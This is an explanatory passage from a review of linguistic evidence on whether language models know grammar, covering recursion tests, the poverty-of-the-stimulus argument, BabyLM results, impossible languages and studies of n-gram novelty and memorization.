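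A second study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), asked about meaning instead of asking for explicit judgements. It gave seven models and 400 people short texts such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than chance, while people were mostly accurate. This is more serious evidence against the models, because anyone who cannot answer has failed to understand a simple passive sentence. But the models' scores varied widely, with ChatGPT-4 at 83% and the next best at 66%. This suggests that the failures came from the limits of particular models, not from their shared basic design.

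### Recursive syntax and OpenAI's o3

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) write that a successful artificial general intelligence would need expertise in the recursive, hierarchical structures that the creative use of language depends on. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model, 26 prompts, three times each.

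The model passed the first seven, including a question about "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". "Dog" can be a verb meaning "follow", so the sentence says that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The researchers then replaced "dog" with "glart", an invented word that was both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "please". They made the sentence ungrammatical by adding an extra "glarts" at the end, but the model accepted it, even with three extra words.

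The model also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense as a comparison, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a surreal but grammatical one. From a list of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five grammatical ones, the reverse of the earlier models' bias towards answering yes. On a finer scale, it put only one of ten borderline sentences in the right category.

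Murphy and colleagues conclude that more computing power alone will not readily give models human-like composition. They acknowledge that their sample was small and they had no human scores for comparison, and that the model's poor tree diagrams may reflect trouble with drawing. The lack of human scores matters a good deal because people often overlook the missing verb in centre-embedded sentences, and comparisons like the one about Beijing sound fine at first, which is why linguists call them illusions. One of the grammatical sentences that the model rejected was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize.

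The claim about general intelligence is a premise of the study, not a finding. To test it, researchers would need to check whether models that fail at these tasks also fail at other tasks that general intelligence requires.

Lupyan calls it absurd to infer that a model lacks grammar because it draws bad tree diagrams. His five-year-old uses language well but cannot draw a syntactic tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. His preliminary tests suggest that in models, too, judging grammar explicitly is a separate skill from using it. Models trained only to predict text could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. They seemed to become able to separate grammar from meaning on request after further training on even a small set of instructions, none of which involved judging grammar.

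In an informal experiment, Lupyan also asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. One of GPT-5's was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated GPT-5's sentences about as meaningless as the human ones.

Murphy and colleagues have a partial answer, because they are also responding to a published claim that language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics. Questions that would challenge a linguist are a fair test of that claim, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model knows English grammar.

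Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, say they were unsure how to answer the "glart" question themselves, because it doesn't specify how the new verb works. They put it to newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged the answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended, with the caveat that the answer could change if the verb assigned the roles of subject and object differently from English "please". The sentence Futrell and Mahowald print has five words and the original had six, so they may not have repeated the test exactly. They also say that they don't generally endorse judging models by single prompts. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that o3-mini's failure marked a lasting limit.

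Earlier models had already varied greatly in how well they could analyze language explicitly. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) gave four models 120 new problems in *Large linguistic models*, a study they later extended to newer systems. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers. In 30 of the problems, the models had to identify recursion, where a structure contains another of the same kind, then draw the sentence's tree and add another layer of recursion. OpenAI's o1 drew trees far better than the other three models.

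Another task used ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". Eliza may want a plaster cast removed, or she may want another woman expelled. All four models called the sentence ambiguous, but only o1 drew trees that correctly showed the two readings. Every sentence in this task was ambiguous, so a model that always said yes would have been right every time. The trees are therefore much better evidence that a model analyzed the sentence. Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 may have done better because it was the only reasoning model of the four.

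### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In the 2023 essay, Chomsky and colleagues made a testable prediction about grammar. They suggested that a program might miss the difference between "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" and "John is too stubborn to talk to". John is the one who won't talk in the first sentence, but in the second, other people can't talk to him. Because "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program might wrongly conclude by analogy that the second sentence means John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

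Piantadosi reports that current models interpret the sentence correctly, as people quickly pointed out online. One person posted ChatGPT's answer in *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, a thread on the forum MetaFilter. According to that answer, John is unwilling to listen to others and communicating with him is difficult or impossible, which is the correct reading.

The prediction failed for at least one model of the time. This is weak evidence about grammar in general, because Piantadosi gives no figures and the thread records a single answer. Chomsky had been using the sentence as an example since the 1980s, so ChatGPT may have learned from an explanation of it. A better test would give models many new sentences, such as "The plumber is too busy to phone", and ask who would be phoning whom. The tests with "what our uncle grabbed" are similar, since they also depend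 on recognizing a missing object, and Piantadosi cites high scores for GPT models on such constructions.

Chomsky and colleagues could reply that a correct reading is not an explanation. They call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience" even when it succeeds. But that is a standard for scientific theories. Ordinary speakers don't meet it either, since most understand the sentence about John but can't say why it means what it does.

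### The String Statistics Strawman

Some linguists think that no test result could show that a language model knows grammar, because of how it learns. Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman" and set it out in four steps, here in slightly different words:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
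3. Since Chomsky's work of 1957, it has been well established that such statistics are not enough to characterize language in the sense of step 1.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in that sense.

A Markov model of text, such as an n-gram model, predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. In 1957, Chomsky observed that probably neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. A model that only counted word sequences would treat them as equally remote from English, but speakers recognize that only the first is grammatical.

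This is a good argument against models that only count sequences. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that predicts the verb from the previous three words has no access to the subject, "keys". Using four words would include it, but a longer phrase between subject and verb would exclude it again. Step 4 does not follow, however, because a network can learn from strings without being limited to counting them. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learn language from sound, but nobody infers that people can represent only acoustic patterns.

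A grammar can also be recursive and assign a probability to every string. Suppose the toy grammar with ten names and five verbs uses the simple pattern 90% of the time and the "thinks that" rule 10% of the time, and picks all names and verbs with equal probability. The probability of "Ann admires Bob" is 0.9 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.0018. The probability of "Cleo thinks that Ann admires Bob" is 0.1 × 1/10 × 0.0018 = 0.000018.

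The fault in the argument doesn't prove that language models have such a grammar, but Ahuja's experiment and the studies of networks' internal activity are evidence that they have at least part of one. A better argument for step 4 would start from observed failures, such as those of the small networks that learned two levels of nesting but not three. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how well models capture more complex patterns.

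### Competence, performance and the human mind

Futrell and Mahowald name Bolhuis and colleagues as proponents of the strawman. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic, require vast amounts of data and analyse "externalized strings of words". They argue that human language rests on an internal system that recursively generates hierarchical structures of thought. They are right that a theory of this system has to explain more than which sentences people produce, because two systems could accept the same sentences and work very differently. But the properties they list for language models do not show that a network lacks hierarchical structure.

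The linguist Roni Katzir bases an objection on the difference between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. People have trouble with "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but they can often work it out given time. In Katzir's view, language models have no such gap, so their errors reveal faulty knowledge. When GPT-3.5 misread a similar sentence, telling it to think longer did not help.

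The results for davinci3 count against this view. Its probabilities closely followed human judgements while its explicit answers were near chance, so they did not directly reflect what it had learned. Extra computation also helps some models, as it did on the Tower of Hanoi.

Katzir also argues that language models cannot separate what is grammatical from what is merely likely. He asked ChatGPT whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". Likelihood can therefore override grammar in a model's answer. People make agreement errors too, as the 85% figure for human accuracy shows, though Katzir would point out that they often correct themselves on a second reading.

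Katzir has since co-written *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that language models could stand in for theories that assume little built-in knowledge of language, but finds the models' help to linguists "quite limited" at present. That judgement concerns how much the models can teach linguists about people. A network could be a poor guide to the human mind and still correctly identify who deceived whom.

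## Learning grammar from limited data

Language models can learn a good deal of grammar, but most need far more text than a child hears. Chomsky and colleagues stressed this difference in their 2023 essay. Their point draws on an older argument, the *poverty of the stimulus*, that children know more grammar than the speech around them could have taught them, so part of their knowledge must be inborn. If this is right, a network with no inborn grammar should fail to learn grammar from text as limited as a child's experience, which researchers can test.

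### The argument, premise by premise

The usual example is how English speakers turn statements into yes-or-no questions. "The boy can swim" becomes "Can the boy swim?", with the auxiliary verb "can" at the front. Two rules would produce this result. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the *hierarchical* rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "The boy who is smiling can swim". The hierarchical rule gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?", and the linear rule gives "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", which is ungrammatical.

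*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. The learner has to find the right rule, h₀, in a set of candidates H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
2. The speech that a child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, so it does not rule out most of the wrong candidates.
3. Children reliably arrive at h₀ anyway.
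4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could tell h₀ from its rivals on this evidence.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that lead them to h₀.

Step 2 depends partly on how often children hear questions like the one about the smiling boy, which could show them which rule is right. The linguists Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that such questions make up less than 0.1% of the speech adults address to children. Adults also don't tell children which questions are ungrammatical. The evidence is scarce, but a child who heard a million sentences could still hear several hundred useful ones.

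Step 3 rests on experiments with children. In a 1987 study by Crain and Nakayama, children from about three to four and a half got 38% of the questions right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80% right. The word "reliably" therefore fits the older children better than the younger ones.

Step 4 is the most disputed, because a learner can also use evidence from sentences that are not questions. For a learner who follows Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates after hearing data D are

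P(h₀ | D) / P(h₁ | D) = [P(h₀) / P(h₁)] × [P(D | h₀) / P(D | h₁)].

The first factor on the right is the learner's initial preference, and the second compares how well the candidates predict the data. If D contains only questions that both rules produce, the second factor is 1, and the data cannot change the initial preference. But a child also hears many statements, and a grammar of nested phrases may predict those better than a grammar of word positions. If it made each of 1,000 sentences 1% more probable, the second factor would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. This example assumes that a grammar of nested phrases has this advantage and that the learner considers such a grammar at all. Nativists can dispute either assumption.

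Some linguists went further and doubted that statistical learning could work no matter how much data it had. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Everaert and colleagues claimed in 2015 that such methods could never distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain built-in formal structures. Large models are strong evidence against this claim. When Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nine types of sentence that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, it scored above 90% on each. Testing the narrower claim, that nobody could learn these things from the amount of language a child hears, requires models trained on much less text.

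### A child's input and a model's

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate that children are around 2 to 7 million words of speech a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. For the first five years, Yang and colleagues collect estimates that run from 6 to 60 million. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens. Its training text was therefore about

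2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 20,000

times as large as a 13-year-old's experience, and about 67,000 times as large as that of a five-year-old who has heard 30 million words. At 7 million words a year, a person would need some 286,000 years to hear that much. Some tokens are only fragments of words, so the ratio in words is somewhat lower, but newer models have generally used more text than Llama 2.

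One main objection in Kodner, Payne and Heinz's 2023 reply to Piantadosi was that people learn a language from several orders of magnitude less data than large models do, so the models' success does not explain how children manage it. This is a good objection to treating large models as a theory of how children learn language. It is weaker evidence of how much text a model needs to learn grammar, because developers also want their models to learn facts, programming and other languages. Researchers can test how much grammar a model learns from less text by training it on smaller datasets.

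### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models on limited data in a yearly competition called the BabyLM challenge. One of its two main tracks allows at most 100 million words of training data, and the other allows at most 10 million. A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years. The organizers supplied a corpus for the first round. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant for children or suitable for them.

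The main test of grammar is BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, on which random guessing scores 50%. The table shows scores from Warstadt and colleagues and later ones from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

| System | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Best organizers' baseline, 2023 | 10 million words | 63% |
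| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86% |
| Simple Diffusion, a 2025 winner | 100 million words | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual people | | Just under 90% |

ELC-BERT was trained on about 1/20,000 as much text as Llama 2 but did slightly better, so most of a large model's data seems unnecessary for learning the grammar that BLiMP covers. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that no system had reached human level but that one probably would within a few years.

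The human figure comes from 20 people who each judged 335 pairs. Using the group's majority answer raises it to 96%, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate standard. By that standard, the gap was still about ten points.

Repetition gave the winners another advantage over children. ELC-BERT's developers ran the model through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times, for totals of at least 45 billion and 20 billion words. Children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but Warstadt and colleagues concede that hundreds of repetitions are not a plausible account of childhood. ELC-BERT, like the BERT design it adapts, also learns by filling in blanks from the words on both sides. Models that predict each word only from the words before it, as listeners have to, do worse. The best of these in Bazin and colleagues'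 comparison, a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words, scored 75%.

Making the training more childlike has not helped much. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried ordering the training material from simple to complex, mostly without consistent gains. Bazin and colleagues report training one GPT-2 model on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and another on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Both scored 61% on BLiMP. They take this as a sign that children and networks learn differently. Adult text may be just as informative as speech to children, or children may respond to something that networks miss, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

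For the 2025 round, the organizers limited teams to ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no competition entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, a version of the 2024 winner retrained under the new limit. That baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry was ahead by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. The rapid progress of the first two rounds had evidently depended in part on repetition.

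The 2025 round also let a small model learn from a larger one. In the winning system, the small model continued stories, and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. With less than a million words of this practice, its stories became much more coherent. Conversation and correction may help children in a similar way, but a teacher model trained on trillions of words can pass on some of what it learned, which makes the small model's data harder to compare with a child's.

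In 2026, the competition grew beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

### Do networks find the hierarchical rule?

A high average score on BLiMP does little to weaken the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because most of BLiMP tests common patterns for which children have plenty of evidence. The argument concerns rare patterns, of which question formation is the most studied.

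In 2018, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both a linear rule and a hierarchical one, so the researchers could test which rule a network followed when the two gave different answers. The results were more mixed than Futrell and Mahowald's summary, which says the networks learned the linear rule. The paper's subtitle refers to "hierarchical generalization without a hierarchical bias". In 2020, the same researchers found that networks built around the tree structure of sentences followed the hierarchical rule more often. At that point the evidence suited nativists fairly well, because the reliable way to get a network to learn the hierarchical rule was to build in structure.

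These networks had learned from artificial sentences. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) instead used 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. According to Bazin and colleagues, a transformer preferred the correct, hierarchical rule in only 26% of the test cases, and a recurrent network in 15%. Both had learned to predict the next word, and neither had any built-in grammar.

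Ahuja and colleagues (2025) reused the artificial data from the 2018 study but changed the training objective. The network had to predict the text, as language models do, rather than only convert statements into questions. This time it learned the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald connect the result to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. Knowing how statements are built helps a network little if it only has to convert them into questions, but a grammar of nested phrases can help throughout the text if it also has to predict every word of the statements.

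The training objective cannot be the whole explanation, because Yedetore's networks also predicted words and still preferred the linear rule. The training text also mattered. Real conversation is full of fragments and set phrases, while an artificial language can contain much clearer signs of structure. Yang and colleagues note that most positive results on question formation, including those from very long training, come from artificial data. Ahuja's experiment shows that a network can prefer the hierarchical question without a built-in rule about clauses, but it leaves open whether a child's input is enough to produce that preference.

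### Four constructions at a child's scale

Yang and colleagues tried to settle the matter for several constructions at once. They built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech, and removed every sentence they had identified as direct evidence for the rules in question. They then tested the models with minimal pairs of four kinds:

- *Questions*, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against a version that moves the wrong auxiliary.
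- *Islands*, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- *Binding*, which governs words such as "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- *Wanna*, which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

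The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it.

| Model and training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | Wanna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, 10 million words | 61 | 58 | 45 | 77 |
| Transformer, 10 million words | 56 | 68 | 53 | 78 |
| Transformer, 50 million words | 54 | 72 | 65 | 85 |
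| Transformer, 100 million words, direct evidence included | 52 | 82 | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | 79 | 95 | 78 | 44 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the transformer scored above chance on all four constructions after only 10 million words without direct evidence. They conclude that it extracted hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence. The 5-gram scores are a reason for more caution, because a model that uses only five words at a time does not represent main clauses, yet it did better than the transformer on questions and about as well on "wanna". Local word patterns can evidently produce scores of this size. The results for islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformer clearly outscored the 5-gram model on them and improved with more text.

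The networks do worst on questions, which makes questions the strongest evidence for Chomsky's view. The transformer's score fell gradually towards 50% as its training text grew from 10 to 100 million words. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did a little better, at around 60%. Putting the direct evidence back into the training text made no consistent difference, so a lack of a few decisive examples doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-2, which was trained on much more text, reached 79%. It scored low on "wanna" because written text rarely contains the word.

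The training sets also differed partly from what a child hears, because they included *TinyStories*, a collection of short stories written by a language model. These stories made up a tenth of the smallest set and more than a fifth of the largest. Text from a large model may reflect patterns that the model learned from far more data than these sets contain.

### Rare phrases and built-in preferences

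Learners can sometimes work out a rare pattern from a common one. English speakers say "a beautiful five days", although "a" does not normally go with a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested models on this construction after training them on text that lacked it, and concluded that models learn rare patterns from less rare ones. For instance, a learner could partly work out the construction from "a few days", which also joins "a" to a plural. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM round had learned a wide range of constructions, including hard ones. These results weaken step 4 for the constructions they cover, because they show that a count of direct examples can badly underestimate the evidence available to a learner.

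Another way to learn from little data is to start with better preferences. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) modelled rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into neural networks, so that a network starts with the biases of a Bayesian learner. This changes the first factor in the formula above. If a learner starts out favouring the hierarchical rule by 100 to 1, neutral data will leave it at 100 to 1, and it will form the right question without having heard one like it. A network can therefore have a strong bias and still keep a general-purpose design, but somebody has to choose the bias. That is a concession to nativists, who have always said that fast learning needs a strong bias, though it does not show that the bias in children is about grammar.

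Yang and colleagues tried three such biases on transformers trained on 10 million words. They first trained one group of networks on strings of matching brackets, which have nested structure but no meaning. For another group, they used an automatic parser to find the structure of each sentence, and trained the networks' attention to favour words that were close together in that structure. The third bias imitated the limited memory of young children by subtracting a penalty of rᵗ × d from the attention score of a word d places back, where t counts the passes through the data and r was 0.6. For a word ten places back, the penalty is 6 on the first pass, which cuts the word's weight relative to the current word by a factor of about 400. By the tenth pass, the penalty is 0.06 and has almost no effect.

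Guidance from sentence structure gave the best results on general grammar tests, followed by the memory limit. The benefits were smaller and less consistent on the four constructions above. Sentence structure helped with questions and binding, and brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. None of the biases closed the gap with children. Yang and colleagues suggest that a learner may need several biases together, and acknowledge that other ways of building in the same ideas might work better. The experiment still counts against a simple form of nativism, which holds that any learner with a sense of hierarchy would learn the rest with almost no further help.

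### What the models still miss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found harder cases in sentences with two gaps. In "Which article did you file without reading?", the article is the missing object of both "file" and "reading". Filling only the first gap makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?" They also tested pairs such as "Which article did you file and read?" and "Which article did you file and read the report?" Bazin and colleagues report that Yedetore's transformer was right 31% of the time on the first type and 69% on the second, while Yedetore's recurrent network was right 49% and 21% of the time.

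Scores far below 50% mean the networks consistently preferred the wrong sentence. They had apparently learned something about gaps that works in simple sentences but gives the wrong answer here. But Bazin and colleagues report no scores for children on the same sentences, so the results are stronger evidence of a limit in these networks than of a difference between them and five-year-olds.

Models can also struggle with simpler islands. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied GPT-2 models trained on child-oriented text. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island that Yang's own models handled better than chance. Chang and colleagues used a stricter test, so a model may often prefer the right sentence in a pair without having learned the constraint that makes it right.

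In commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, other critics (Howitt and Lidz, and separately McDermott-Hinman and Feiman) question whether models develop as children do. Yang's comparison gives them some support. In earlier studies of binding, children scored 57.5% at about four and 89.4% at about six. The transformers scored 53% with 10 million words and 73% with 100 million, which is more than most people have heard by their teens. On questions, children improved sharply and the small models did not improve. The figures are not directly comparable, because the children acted out or produced sentences while the models compared pairs of them, but the different tasks do not easily explain why only the children improved on questions.

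The transformers also resembled children in finding clauses like "the man who the boy did see" harder than "the man who did read the book". Futrell and Mahowald accept that models may follow a different path from children, but reply that they are still worth studying because no earlier artificial system learned language this well. That is enough to make them useful for finding out what a learner can do without, though not to make them a model of a child.

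### Impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues' second argument about learning is that language models can learn too much. Linguists call a language *impossible* if it breaks constraints that they believe all human languages obey. For example, a language might form the negative by always making "not" the fourth word, whatever the structure of the sentence. According to the 2023 essay, language models learn such languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing from the models about why human languages are the way they are.

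Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models on impossible variants of English. Futrell and Mahowald, two of the co-authors, say every variant was harder to learn than English. They attribute this to biases in the networks that happen to suit language. One is a bias toward *information locality*, the tendency of nearby words to carry information about each other. Human languages have this property to a high degree, and scrambling the words of a sentence destroys much of it.

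In their commentary, Bowers and Mitchell say instead that the study found only two impossible languages that were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald call this a mischaracterization. They also reject Bowers and Mitchell's suggestion that the study concluded that learners need no linguistic biases, because it attributed its results to such biases. If Futrell and Mahowald's account of their own data is right, Chomsky's claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well is false for the languages in the study. This does not rule out the weaker claim that models can learn some languages that people could not.

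But people may be less restricted than the argument assumes. In 2003, Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian and an impossible variant of it. Futrell and Mahowald report that the volunteers learned the variant about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Chomsky's defenders can answer that adults might use general reasoning to solve an artificial rule as a puzzle, and that this is weak evidence about how a child acquires a first language. That answer is plausible, but it makes the claim about people much harder to test, because no one can raise a child on an impossible language. It also means that learning an impossible language cannot by itself show that a learner lacks the human language faculty, since the volunteers had that faculty and still learned the variant.

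The argument would prove little about premise 3 even if models easily learned every impossible language. A model that mastered English along with many languages no human community could speak would still have mastered English. If anything, it would be a more flexible learner than a human, which gives people worried about capable machines no reason to worry less.

### How much has to be innate

Every learner needs some inductive bias, which makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. The dispute is about what kind. In one tradition of generative linguistics, the child starts with a limited set of possible grammars and uses experience to make a few choices among them. Futrell and Mahowald think neural networks are evidence for a looser bias made up of many soft preferences, some of which are useful far beyond language. Rawski and Heinz object that every learner also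 has hard limits, since it can consider only the hypotheses its design allows. Futrell and Mahowald agree but regard such limits as trivial, because a large network can represent so many grammars that its preferences almost entirely determine which one it learns.

The evidence partly favours Futrell and Mahowald. General-purpose networks learn grammar well when they have enough text, which rules out the claim that only a learner with built-in syntax could do so. But step 5 of the argument is about children, and networks trained on a child's scale of data fall short on exactly the constructions that nativists chose. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that learning without a language-specific bias is impossible. A single network that mastered Yang's questions from 50 million words of ordinary speech, in a few passes,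 would do a great deal to settle the matter. Failures could not settle it the other way, because the next design might succeed.

Researchers do not yet know why children need so much less data than language models to learn grammar. Children hear speech together with gestures and shared attention, which text leaves out, but sight cannot be essential because blind children also learn to talk. Children may have a bias for grammar, a better general learning method, or both. The data gap is good evidence that language models do not learn as children do, but not that a trained model lacks grammar. It may also limit how fast AI improves in fields where data is scarce.

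## Whether models produce new sentences and words

A model could have learned the grammar of English and still mostly repeat its training text. Premise 1 is that people produce new sentences without limit, and some writers who dismiss AI risk argue that language models only remix what people have already written. Researchers can test part of this argument by searching a model's training data for the sentences it writes.

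Whether models produce new sentences depends on what "new" means. A sentence can be a new string of words, have a new grammatical structure or express a new meaning, and a sentence that is new in any of these ways may still lack a valuable idea. "The feline slumbered atop the rug" may be a new string, but its meaning is old. People say "It's closed" all the time, and someone can still learn from it that a particular shop is shut.

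### Counting new sequences

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The *n-gram novelty* of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training data. If the training data consists of "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat slept on the mat", and a model writes "the dog slept on the cat", then one of the five 2-grams in the model's sentence, "dog slept", is new, so the sentence's 2-gram novelty is 20%.

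| Length | Sequences in the sentence | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | None | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "dog slept" | 20% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the dog slept", "dog slept on", "on the cat" | 75% |
| 4 words | 3 | All of them | 100% |

In real text too, longer sequences are more likely to be new, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length. If each word has ten sensible choices, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of fifteen words, and a collection of 334 billion words could contain at most about one in 3,000 of them.

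People constantly say things that nobody has said before, but any long enough string of words is usually new. A program that picked words at random would score close to 100% for novelty on all but the shortest sequences. A novelty score therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the score of human writing and check whether the text makes sense.

### Models compared with human writers

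The first study of this kind was *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a set of tests called RAVEN. The study tested three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages from outside its training data, and the researchers compared its continuations with how the passages actually continued.

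In the Wikipedia experiment, 6% of the word pairs in the human text were new, compared with 2–3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% and 17–22%. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

McCoy and colleagues also compared the grammatical trees of whole sentences, leaving out the words. In GPT-2's text, 64% of sentences had a tree that matched no training sentence, compared with 61% in human text, so GPT-2 was evidently not just putting words into memorized templates. New grammatical links between two words, such as a particular noun as the subject of a particular verb, were rarer in GPT-2's text (3% of links) than in human text (5%).

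Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, used a much larger collection, the Pile, which is the training data of the Pythia models. They indexed all 334 billion of its tokens to look up sequences of any length quickly. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

The results were the reverse of RAVEN's. In text by the largest Pythia model, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in the human text. Of the ten-token sequences, 93% were new in the model's text and 98% in the human text.

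The studies differed in two ways that could explain this. First, McCoy's models chose each word from the 40 most probable ones, while Merrill's could choose any token. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the choice, their model's short sequences also became less novel than human ones. Second, McCoy's human text came from the same collections as the training data, so it may have contained duplicates. Merrill and colleagues found that 13.6% of the documents held out from the Pile shared a run of at least 100 tokens with it. Such overlap makes human writing look less original than it is.

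Larger Pythia models repeated longer sequences from the Pile. At each token, the researchers measured the longest sequence ending there that also occurred in the Pile. Its length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for human-written text.

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combine results for different sequence lengths into a single score, the Creativity Index. For a minimum length L, they calculate the share of words in a text that are not in any sequence of L or more words found in a reference collection. In the example above, "slept on the" is the only sequence of at least three words that also occurs in the training data. It covers three of the six words, so the share for L = 3 is 50%. The Creativity Index is the sum of these shares for a range of L values.

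The reference collection was RedPajama, a set of 900 million web documents. The human texts were published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches. Models including ChatGPT and Llama 2 wrote continuations of the opening sentences of such texts. People scored 52% higher than the models on novels, 31% on poems and 115% on speeches, an average of 66%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made almost no difference.

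Lu and colleagues compare the models to DJs who mix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers. But they acknowledge that their human sample consists of successful professionals, and scores also vary a good deal among human writers. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, which does not show that *Twilight*'s author lacks the human capacity for language.

The researchers could not test GPT-4 in the same way because its training data was newer than RedPajama and partly private. Instead, they had three other models write a reference collection. Measured against that collection, people scored 30% higher than GPT-4. This comparison favours people, because one language model's text is likely to resemble another's even if neither has copied anything.

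All these models are old by late 2026. The studies are still good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat sentences, because even those early models wrote mostly new ones.

### Copying and memorization

Models do sometimes copy at length. GPT-2 reproduced several passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the data causes most of this copying. All three models trained on Wikipedia wrote the same 100-word sequence, which occurs 56 times in Wikipedia's 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. The largest Pythia model copied the opening of a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile and that a human programmer would also copy.

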